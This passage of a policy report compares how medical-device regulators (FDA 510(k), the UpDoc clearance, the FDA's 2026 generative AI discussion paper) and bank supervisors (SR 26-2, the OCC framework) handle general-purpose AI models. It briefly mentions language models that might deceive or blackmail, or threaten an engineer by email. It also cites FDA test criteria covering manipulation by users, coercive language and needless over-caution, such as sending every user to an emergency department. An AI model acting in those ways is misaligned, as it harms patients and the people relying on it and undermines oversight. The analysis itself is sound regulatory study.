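The 510(k) route has reasonable defenders. Requiring a full trial for every modest change to a familiar device would be slow and expensive, and might keep improvements from patients. Reviewers can also ask for performance data, including clinical data, when a comparison on paper is not enough. In a statement defending the programme, the FDA said it cleared 3,173 devices through 510(k) in 2017, or 82% of the devices it cleared or approved that year, and described efforts to strengthen the reviews. The American Hospital Association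 complains that the route is too restrictive because it limits how many uses a manufacturer can seek clearance for at one time.

A 510(k) is therefore only as informative as its supporting data. For a device that contains a general-purpose model, similarity to an older product should count for little unless the manufacturer has tested the new part.

### Changes and duties after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead ask the FDA to authorise specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes each change, explains how the manufacturer will test the result, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

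The first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They suit planned improvements well but are harder to write for a language model that another company updates, because the device maker may not know what will change.

After clearance, the manufacturer must maintain a quality system, keep its labelling accurate and, like the infusion pump's maker, report injuries and malfunctions. These reports depend on somebody noticing that the device contributed to the harm. A model that slowly loses accuracy may never cause an event that anyone recognises as a malfunction.

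Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Health Institute, warns that AI devices often perform well in testing but less reliably on patients whose data differ from the development data. Coleman's earlier paper, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), proposed extra monitoring only where unpredictable output could cause meaningful harm. This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a hospital might have to monitor a device to discover that it is unpredictable.

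### Europe and the UK

The EU also starts from a device's intended use, but it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a professional can review. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 device regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, a private organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. A decision-support tool could therefore reach American doctors without FDA review but need outside assessment before it could be sold in the EU.

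Great Britain still uses rules based on older EU law, which leave more software in class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. In 2025, NHS England advised that a tool that only transcribes a consultation is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise it probably is. By that reasoning, the discharge tool would probably count as a device in England, even if its American supplier could present it as a writing aid.

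### What UpDoc's language model does

UpDoc, the diabetes software discussed earlier, is the best-documented case of a language model near a regulated dosing decision. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes it as software that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Patients can report blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text.

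A clinician sets the treatment plan in advance, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. For example, the rule might add two units when the average of three morning readings is above the target. The software then calculates each instruction from the plan. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same plan and readings always produce the same dose.

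The software has a "Conversation Service", which contains the UpDoc Agent, and a separate "Clinical Service". The summary does not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* compares the summary with one of the device maker's patents, in which a language model conducts the conversation and extracts the facts, while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. The consultancy describes the result as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

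This design removes the worst hazard, a language model that invents a dose, but the conversation can still cause harm. If the software recorded a spoken blood sugar reading of "seventy" as "one-seventy", the dosing rule, though working correctly, might raise the insulin dose of a patient whose blood sugar was already low. The maximum dose would limit the harm, and having the patient confirm each number on the screen would probably prevent most such errors.

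UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an earlier insulin-dosing system with the same intended use. In comparing the two, the FDA lists different supported insulins but does not discuss the conversational agent. It marks non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company did submit software tests, a risk analysis and studies in which representative patients and clinicians used the product. Those studies could reveal a confusing conversation, but the public record gives no error rate for converting speech into a blood sugar reading.

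The FDA also authorised a change control plan covering six kinds of change. Under the plan, UpDoc can add languages, newly approved insulins, new ways of entering data and some dosing features, such as adjustments for meals. Every change must pass all the planned tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly. None of the six categories expressly covers replacing the language model, which may be the change most likely to alter the conversation.

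In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". A government spokesperson told the publication that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. This seems to conflict with UpDoc's June 2026 announcement, which, according to McGuireWoods, described the company's product as the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing language models.

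The two accounts are compatible if the FDA classifies UpDoc by the function it reviewed. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the product as a drug dose calculator, cleared on 23 December 2025. UpDoc is a cleared device that, according to its maker, contains a language model, but its clearance is not evidence that the FDA has accepted a language model's clinical judgement.

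MedTech Dive's wording is still slightly too strong, because a more ambitious product had reached patients by then. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (Giese, 2026) describes Unpacked, an AI voice agent from Limbic that provides talking therapy for depression by telephone under clinicians' supervision. The FDA has not authorised Unpacked but allows it on the market through a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first obtaining authorisation.

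### A stated purpose is not enough

Software can still be unsafe when generative AI is kept out of the decision, as one sepsis alarm shows. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it although the FDA had not reviewed its performance. The model had one stated purpose and a well-defined set of inputs.

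In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, while Epic's documents had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

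Epic disputed the findings, arguing that hospitals needed to tune the model and that the researchers had chosen an unsuitable threshold. In 2022 it released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. This was an improvement, but it also confirmed that the model's performance elsewhere had been a poor guide to how it would perform on a particular ward. A later Michigan study of the original model found that it did little better than chance once the researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians began to suspect sepsis. In 2024, the FDA authorised a competing sepsis product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route.

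A general-purpose model might do better or worse at the same task, but the hospital would still need to test it on its own patients and count only the warnings that came early enough to help.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, the FDA asked how it should judge products with too many possible inputs to test them all. The document is neither guidance nor policy, and the FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do everything it discusses there.

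It suggests grading each function on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving neutral information, to urging someone towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Telling a patient how to adjust insulin carries much more risk than recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, although both are only advice. Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

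According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the FDA treat forceful advice as less directive. The agency may also rate advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to professionals, because patients are less able to spot an error. It would count excessive caution as a harm too, so a chatbot that sent every user to an emergency department would not be considered safe.

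Under its grid, the FDA would grade a failure by its effect, as aviation regulators do, but it would also consider how independently the software acts, and so how easily a person could stop an error. This suits language models, which can give the same advice in several tones. But Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how positions on the grid map to device classes I to III, or how much testing each position would require. Manufacturers therefore cannot yet use the grid to plan a submission.

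To gather the evidence, the agency proposes an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes it. The manufacturer would first run large numbers of tests without patients. They would apply to the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone". The FDA suggests ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose according to use and risk:

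| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Too little urgency, too much, or a slow response as a case develops |
| Staying within scope | Drift, manipulation by users, and needless refusals |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors about guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
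| Gathering information | Missing questions and conclusions reached too early |
| Calculation | Wrong doses, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive language, and encouragement to over-rely on the device |
| Robustness | Different answers when someone repeats or rewords a question |
| Performance across groups | Worse results for some dialects, accents or populations |
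| Acting with tools | Unnoticed tool errors and irreversible steps without a human check |

For the discharge tool, testers might run the same record through it 50 times and compare the doses, then repeat the test with the medicines in a different order. The people judging the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA would consider another language model as the judge if it met the same standard of independence.

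Comparing a model with a doctor has limits. A medical examination tests only a small part of what a doctor knows, but examiners can reasonably assume that someone who passes will not make certain elementary mistakes. That assumption is less safe for a language model, which may answer a difficult question about kidney disease correctly and then miscopy a number.

The FDA therefore adds clinical confirmation, with five approaches:

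1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on past patient data and compares its answers with a reference or expert judgement.
2. Shadow deployment runs it during real care but hides its output from the staff treating the patients.
3. Standardised patient interactions use trained actors to play out set cases.
4. Clinician adjudication has independent clinicians assess the device's output in real cases.
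5. A prospective study follows people as they use the device, sometimes comparing randomly assigned groups.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would suit the discharge tool, because pharmacists could compare its hidden drafts with the sheets patients received. Giese argues that neither works for a conversational device, since its answers change what the patient says next.

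Limbic's published study illustrates what the more demanding approaches involve. The company randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians who did not know which was which rated the transcripts. The model averaged 3.2 alone and 4.5 inside the software, where it also outscored the human therapists. This is promising evidence that the product around a model can matter as much as the model. But Giese notes that the ratings measured how well the session was conducted, not whether anyone recovered, and that the volunteers did not complete a course of treatment.

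The study also reported tests of individual safeguards. The component that looks for signs of suicide risk or danger to others scored 0.69 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect. That score is a good reason for Limbic's practice of excluding people with suicidal thoughts from the service and having clinicians supervise it.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

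The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after release. To monitor a device, manufacturers might periodically repeat their original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for changes in performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can reveal failures nobody predicted and continues when the model changes. The approach also lets a small company earn revenue before it has paid for all its evidence. The consultancy has a commercial interest in quicker clearance, but it is right that premarket testing cannot cover everything people will ask a language model.

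However, the first patients bear the additional risk. Monitoring may also be slow to detect problems. A random review of 1% of the discharge tool's drafts would find, on average, only two of the year's 200 dangerous ones, so the hospital might take a long time to notice that the rate had doubled. Reviewing a larger share of the drafts that include high-risk drugs would help.

The FDA should accept less premarket evidence only when the likely harm is limited, staff can detect it quickly, and the manufacturer has committed to withdrawing the product if errors reach a specified level. Unpacked's restrictions on who can enrol are a better model for doing this than launching without restrictions and then looking for problems.

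### A confidential file on the underlying model

The FDA also proposes a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer could use it to give the agency confidential information about the model's architecture, sources of training data, known failures in health care, performance across groups, safeguards and the developer's commitment to give notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file in their own submissions with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that this is similar to how a manufacturer of drug capsules can tell the FDA what its capsules contain without telling the drug company.

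Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The supplier of the discharge tool might never see the file but would still need enough information to write its own risk analysis.

Unlike a capsule, an AI model can also change after the regulator has read its master file. The file would be most useful if developers kept old versions of the model available and reported changes before making them. The FDA acknowledges that developers may have "limited incentive to disclose", and a large developer may see little reason to accept more scrutiny for a small part of its business. Hospitals could create an incentive by preferring products whose underlying model has a file.

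### What respondents asked the FDA to do

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups wanted technology companies, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools, though hospitals still control the records and staffing.

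In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and model developers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and discourage investment.

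Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. The two axes would not apply to a product that the FDA does not regard as a device, so a patient might get insulin advice from a closely regulated app or from a general chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed.

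### The medical device answers to the six questions

1. **What does the regulator approve?** It clears or approves a finished device for a stated use. A general-purpose model inside the device gets no separate approval, and a master file would not change that.

2. **Who sets the acceptable risk?** The manufacturer sets its own criteria under ISO 14971, and the regulator judges whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. There is no common numerical limit like aviation's.

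3. **What evidence does the sector require?** It requires risk analysis, software records and performance tests suited to the device, with clinical trials usual only for the highest class. A 510(k) can rely heavily on similarity to an older product.

4. **Who checks it independently?** FDA staff review most class II and all class III devices, and notified bodies do similar work in the EU. They mostly examine evidence that the manufacturer produced. Low-risk devices, and software outside the definition, may get no independent check before use.

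5. **How does the sector handle changes?** Significant changes need a new submission unless an authorised plan already covers them. The FDA has not settled how device makers should handle changes that a model's developer initiates.

6. **Where does a general-purpose model stand?** It can stay outside the rules as a general chatbot or enter them as part of a device. UpDoc shows that the FDA will clear a product in which fixed rules control the dose. By September 2026, the agency had not authorised a device on the basis of generative AI's own clinical judgement, although its TEMPO pilot had allowed one to treat patients under supervision.

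## How banks control model risk, and where generative AI fits

A bank can usually start using a new lending model without first getting a regulator's approval. The bank validates its own models, and supervisors later examine how well it did so. The main exceptions are the models large banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold, which generally need a regulator's permission.

The harm is different too. A bad lending model can lose the bank a lot of money, or lead it to refuse reliable borrowers because of their race or where they live. Banks expect some predictions to be wrong and hold reserves and capital to absorb the losses, which partly explains why supervisors accept models they know are imperfect. An airline has no comparable way to absorb a crash. But reserves and capital protect the bank and its depositors, not people who were wrongly refused a mortgage.

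### The procedure in SR 26-2

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On 17 April 2026 they set out a joint approach to models in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

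A bank normally starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default is therefore a model, but a spreadsheet that adds up deposits and a fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 are not.

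The bank then assesses each model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, and the bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is a matter of judgement. For example, a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier than one that forecasts customer call volumes. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would increase its materiality. Banks use materiality much as aviation uses assurance levels, but each bank sets its own grades, and no grade comes with a fixed list of objectives.

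Validators normally review a model's conceptual soundness before its first use, examining its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For a default model, they might ask whether loans made during a long boom provide much evidence about a recession, and whether the developers tested the model on later loans than those used to build it. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies suggest comparing it with other models or using techniques that show which inputs drive its output. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

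Once the model is running, outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring looks for changes that could make the model less accurate, such as new products, different customers or a weaker economy.

All of this depends on what the agencies call effective challenge, which means critical analysis by experts. They need to understand the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

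JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion on trades in 2012 shows why model reviewers' standing within a bank matters. The office that invested the bank's spare cash adopted a new model of how much its trades might lose, and its reported risk fell by about half. Staff ran the calculation in spreadsheets they filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The bank's reviewers had noticed the manual process and asked the office to automate it, but they approved the model anyway. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that pressure for a quick decision had made the reviewers more willing to overlook the model's flaws.

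### When a model predicts 2% and 3% occurs

Suppose a bank's model gives 10,000 personal loans an average 2% chance of default within a year, and 3% of them default. The bank expected 200 defaults and got 300. If each default costs the bank $10,000, the extra 100 defaults cost it $1 million.

The validators first ask whether the 300 defaults could be bad luck. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 14 defaults (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), and 300 would be about seven standard deviations above the expected 200. But one factory closure can put hundreds of borrowers out of work on the same day, so the validators can't rule out a bad year from this calculation alone.

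They also check that they are comparing like with like. The model may predict how many loans will be at least 90 days overdue, while the collections department counts a loan as defaulted after 60 days. If the definitions match, the validators break the results down by the risk bands that the model assigned. Two very different patterns could produce the same total:

| Model's risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults, pattern A | Actual defaults, pattern B |
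|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,000 | 25 | 38 | 120 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 45 | 67 | 50 |
| High | 2,000 | 130 | 195 | 130 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 300 |

In pattern A, every band has about 1.5 times as many defaults as predicted. A weaker economy would be a likely cause. The model still ranks borrowers correctly, so the bank can recalibrate it. Until the developers have done that, the bank can apply an overlay (a manual adjustment to the output) that multiplies each estimate by 1.5.

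In pattern B, the model predicts defaults well in the middle and high bands, but "low-risk" borrowers default more often than middle-risk ones. Multiplying every estimate by 1.5 would overcharge the borrowers whose risk the model had estimated correctly. The validators would look for a problem specific to the low band, such as customers from a new mobile app who overstate their incomes. They might also find that the bank had built the model for existing customers and was now using it on new ones. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

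Outcomes analysis is also incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects good borrowers can look excellent in a table like this one. Validators can get some indication by comparing the borrowers the model accepted. If those from one neighbourhood default much less often than everyone else, the model may have applied a stricter standard to applicants from there. Some lenders also approve a small random sample of applicants the model would have rejected, accepting extra losses to find out how many repay.

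### Models whose code and data the bank cannot see

Banks buy many of their models, and the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still validate the model, using its own staff or outsiders. It should learn what it can about the vendor's design, development data and performance, then monitor the model and compare its predictions with outcomes. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the changes.

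This can work reasonably well for a credit score. The bank can run the vendor's model on 50,000 of its own past loans, using only the information available when it made them, and see whether the borrowers with bad scores were the ones who defaulted. A good result is useful evidence even if the vendor never explains the formula. The bank still can't tell whether the formula relies on a pattern that is about to disappear, so it has to keep checking.

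### What changed from SR 11-7

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in April 2011. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column, SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments could go bad together. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a more routine reason: banks were using more models, partly because of new capital rules. The law firm compares the two versions in detail, and the main differences are these:

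| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that fits the definition | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Size of bank | No threshold at first | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice, including on how to pay them | Enough independence to stay objective |
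| Board of directors | Approves policies and reviews them annually | No specific duties |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Understanding the model, monitoring it and analysing outcomes |

The agencies also wrote that non-compliance with SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations, and banks tended to treat it as a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review new rules.

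Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice, but an examiner can no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. If a bank has not reviewed its loan-default model for three years, for example, the examiner would have to explain why the neglect was dangerous for that bank.

This is a reasonable way to stop banks spending money on annual reviews of trivial models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not need to validate models every year. But the change may weaken a bank's own validators. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer settle the argument by saying that the regulator expects a review. JPMorgan's reviewers gave way even when SR 11-7 was in force.

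### Why the procedure stalls for an office assistant

Staff might use the bank's general office assistant to summarise contracts, draft letters to customers, answer questions about lending policy and write spreadsheet formulas. The validators can try to apply the same procedure to it, but they have difficulty at almost every step.

If the inventory had a single entry for "office assistant", it would not show that one team was using the assistant to summarise complaints and another to prepare loan files. Listing every use would be more informative, but employees can invent a new one at any time. Materiality is also difficult to assess, because the assistant has no portfolio whose size the bank can measure. Its mistakes can range from a harmless error in a lunch invitation to an error in a loan agreement summary that could cost millions.

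Validators also can do little to assess conceptual soundness. The developer of a model that predicts loan defaults can explain why it includes a borrower's job history, but nobody can explain in that way why a language model left a clause out of a summary.

Outcomes analysis is the hardest part to apply to generative AI. Validators can eventually check a credit model's predictions against whether borrowers defaulted, but no later event establishes whether a summary was right, and two good summaries of the same contract may share hardly a sentence. The bank could have experts grade a sample. Suppose they review 200 of the week's 20,000 requests and find 190 answers acceptable. The resulting 95% acceptance rate counts a clumsy letter and a wrong payment instruction as equal failures. It may also change next month because employees have started asking harder questions, even if the assistant's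 ability hasn't changed.

Another opinion column, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that validating generative AI tools before use is "nearly impossible" because vendors keep updating them and employees keep finding new uses. It contrasts them with credit models, whose behaviour it says a bank can fully understand in advance. That overstates how well a bank can understand credit models, as the missed defaults in the example suggest. Their advantage is that the bank can discover, measure and correct for their errors.

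The difficulty comes mainly from the assistant's open-ended use. If the bank allowed it only to copy an applicant's annual income from a payslip into a form, validators could compare 1,000 of its answers with the payslips and report an error rate. They still could not explain the errors, but they are in much the same position with a credit score whose vendor keeps the formula secret.

### Footnote 3

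In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies wrote that generative and agentic AI models "are novel and rapidly evolving" and "not within the scope of this guidance". Agentic AI systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text. The footnote adds that a bank's risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Other kinds of machine learning remain within its scope.

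Generative AI is therefore exempt from the model risk procedure but still subject to supervision. Lending laws also apply, so an American bank that refuses someone credit must be able to give the specific reasons, whatever software it used.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the exclusion two weeks later in a speech titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She argued that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose. The ABA Banking Journal reports that she also wanted regulators to assess whether their existing guidance was "fit for the future".

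Those who welcome the exclusion think it makes room for more suitable rules. The column on regulatory silence points out that a bank also takes a risk by not using a model. Criminals can use AI to find flaws in a bank's software without validating anything first, so a bank that spends a year validating its defensive tools may be less safe than one that deploys them quickly and monitors them closely. This argument is strong for cyber defence, where delay clearly leaves a bank exposed, but much weaker for lending, where a bank can keep using its old model while it tests the new one.

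The other reading is that the agencies left a gap. The column on unanswered questions agrees that they were right to stop applying SR 11-7 to language models, but criticizes them for putting nothing in its place. Its particular concern is AI agents that work in sequence. Suppose one agent reads a company's accounts, a second rates its credit and a third sets its borrowing limit. If the first misreads a loss as a profit, the bank may make a bad loan even if the other two work perfectly. SR 11-7 assigned an owner and a validator to each model, and the column's open question is who would be responsible for the whole chain.

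Another weakness of the exclusion is that it depends on the technology rather than the use. A bank could replace its loan-default model with a language model that reads each application and estimates the chance of default. Validators could test those estimates on 10,000 loans as before, so the reason for leaving generative AI out would not apply. Yet the bank would have moved one of its most important models outside the guidance by choosing a less transparent technology. Examiners could still object on safety and soundness grounds, but the agencies could have avoided the problem by excluding only uses with no measurable outcome.

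The agencies also planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said it would come "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a more specific framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), for evaluating banks' use of AI in ordinary business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC uses the term "super intelligence", which follows an executive order from that autumn, for everything previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It does not mean that the software is smarter than people. Because SR 26-2 already covers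 other kinds of AI, the framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and edited the text.

The framework imposes no requirements on banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Many presumably will do so anyway, since they can learn from it what an examiner may ask.

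The OCC starts with purpose and permitted use. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, and what actions it can take. The bank may also specify when a person has to review the output or suspend the system. It would do this before deployment and again after any material change. For the office assistant, the record might permit summaries of loan files but forbid recommendations on whether to lend. An examiner could then compare the assistant's actual use with the record, and might find that a lending manager had started using it to score mortgage applicants.

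The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may weigh include the consequences of a wrong decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system acts, and how sensitive its data are. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

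This is a better basis for sorting than the one in SR 26-2, which excludes simple fixed rules because they are not models and generative AI because it is new. SR 26-2 would probably not cover an agent that follows fixed rules but can move money, while the November framework could put it in a high tier.

For riskier uses, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. It distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each output or action before it takes effect, from one "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. The choice may depend partly on volume, since one person could approve 50 large payments a day but could only monitor 50,000 small ones.

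The framework includes vendors in assurance, alongside testing, documentation and internal audit. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work according to how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. It may also reconsider its privacy controls when the model or its provider changes. These suggestions are sensible but give the bank no new power over a vendor.

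The framework is only for the OCC's examiners, so two similar banks could face different questions depending on which agency supervises them. But it lets the OCC learn what banks are doing before writing rules, and the agency plans to update the framework regularly.

### Other supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, usually alongside a federal agency. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. These materials matter because most of the banks are well below the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2. A week later Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners could use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

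Examiners are already asking banks about AI, ahead of any new rules. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that three top American regulators have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. These questions are about attacks and disruption across the financial system, which a bank could suffer even if all its own models were accurate.

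The UK's model risk principles, which have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital, contain no exclusion like the one in footnote 3. They define a model broadly enough to include methods with qualitative output, so a language model that writes summaries can fall within the principles, although the definition does not cover how validators should assess a summary. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, so supervisors have someone to question when a chain of agents goes wrong.

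In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed AI guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines expressly cover generative AI and agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and grade them by impact, complexity and how much it relied on them. Listing uses instead of models would suit the office assistant better than SR 26-2 does, although the institution would still have to find out what its employees were doing with it.

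An international approach may follow from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies and has consulted on sound practices for adopting AI. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, given in July, Bowman (2026) expected the board to finish its report later that year.

### Banking's answers to the six questions

1. **What does the regulator approve?** It approves few individual models, mainly those that determine a bank's capital. For the rest, it supervises how the bank manages its models.

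2. **Who sets the acceptable risk?** The bank does, by choosing its own performance thresholds and deciding which models are material. The regulators set no general limit on how often a model may be wrong.

3. **What evidence does the sector require?** Supervisors look for a clear purpose, a review of the design, tests, and comparisons of predictions with outcomes. They expect more for material models, but SR 26-2 does not make any of it compulsory.

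4. **Who checks it independently?** Experts inside the bank or hired by it do most of the checking, and examiners then judge whether the process was sound. Most models get no outside check before use.

5. **How does the sector handle changes?** The bank decides when a change calls for new validation, and usually needs no approval. It has to rely on contracts and its own monitoring to learn about changes that a vendor makes.

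6. **Where does a general-purpose model stand?** American banks can use one now, under their general duties to manage risk and obey the law. SR 26-2 excludes it, and the OCC's framework guides examiners without binding banks. The UK's principles can cover it, and Singapore has proposed guidelines that would.

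## Limiting the use and adding safeguards around the model

An organisation that wants to use a general-purpose model for serious work in aviation, medicine or banking should narrow what the model will do. A hospital group considering such a model for discharge instructions, for example, can do most of this before it tests anything. It has to decide whether the task needs a general-purpose model at all, write down the intended use, look for hazards, and choose safeguards against them.

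### Does the task need a general-purpose model?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* that many tasks do not need a general-purpose model. He wrote in the New York Times in 2025 that the industry cannot guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions. He contrasts generative AI with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and with Waymo's driving software. In his view, these systems will not deceive or blackmail anyone because they operate within much narrower limits. His essay in the Straits Times adds that specialised tools are "often more effective".

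The argument about misbehaviour is sound, because a program that can only output protein structures cannot threaten an engineer by email. But a narrow tool can still be inaccurate, as hospitals that relied on Epic's sepsis alarm found. A hospital using a general-purpose model can also get some of the same protection by restricting what the model can read, write and do.

Specialised tools seem to be more effective than general-purpose models on some tasks but not others. They have done well with medical images and signals. *ECG-R1* (2026) compared models on five sets of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The commercial general-purpose models detected abnormalities little better than chance, while specialised ones did far better. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a small model that Google adapted for medicine,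 beat much larger general-purpose models on medical image tasks. Its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

The results for written questions are more mixed. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. The researchers warn that the models also differed in age and size, so the result does not show that medical training is useless.

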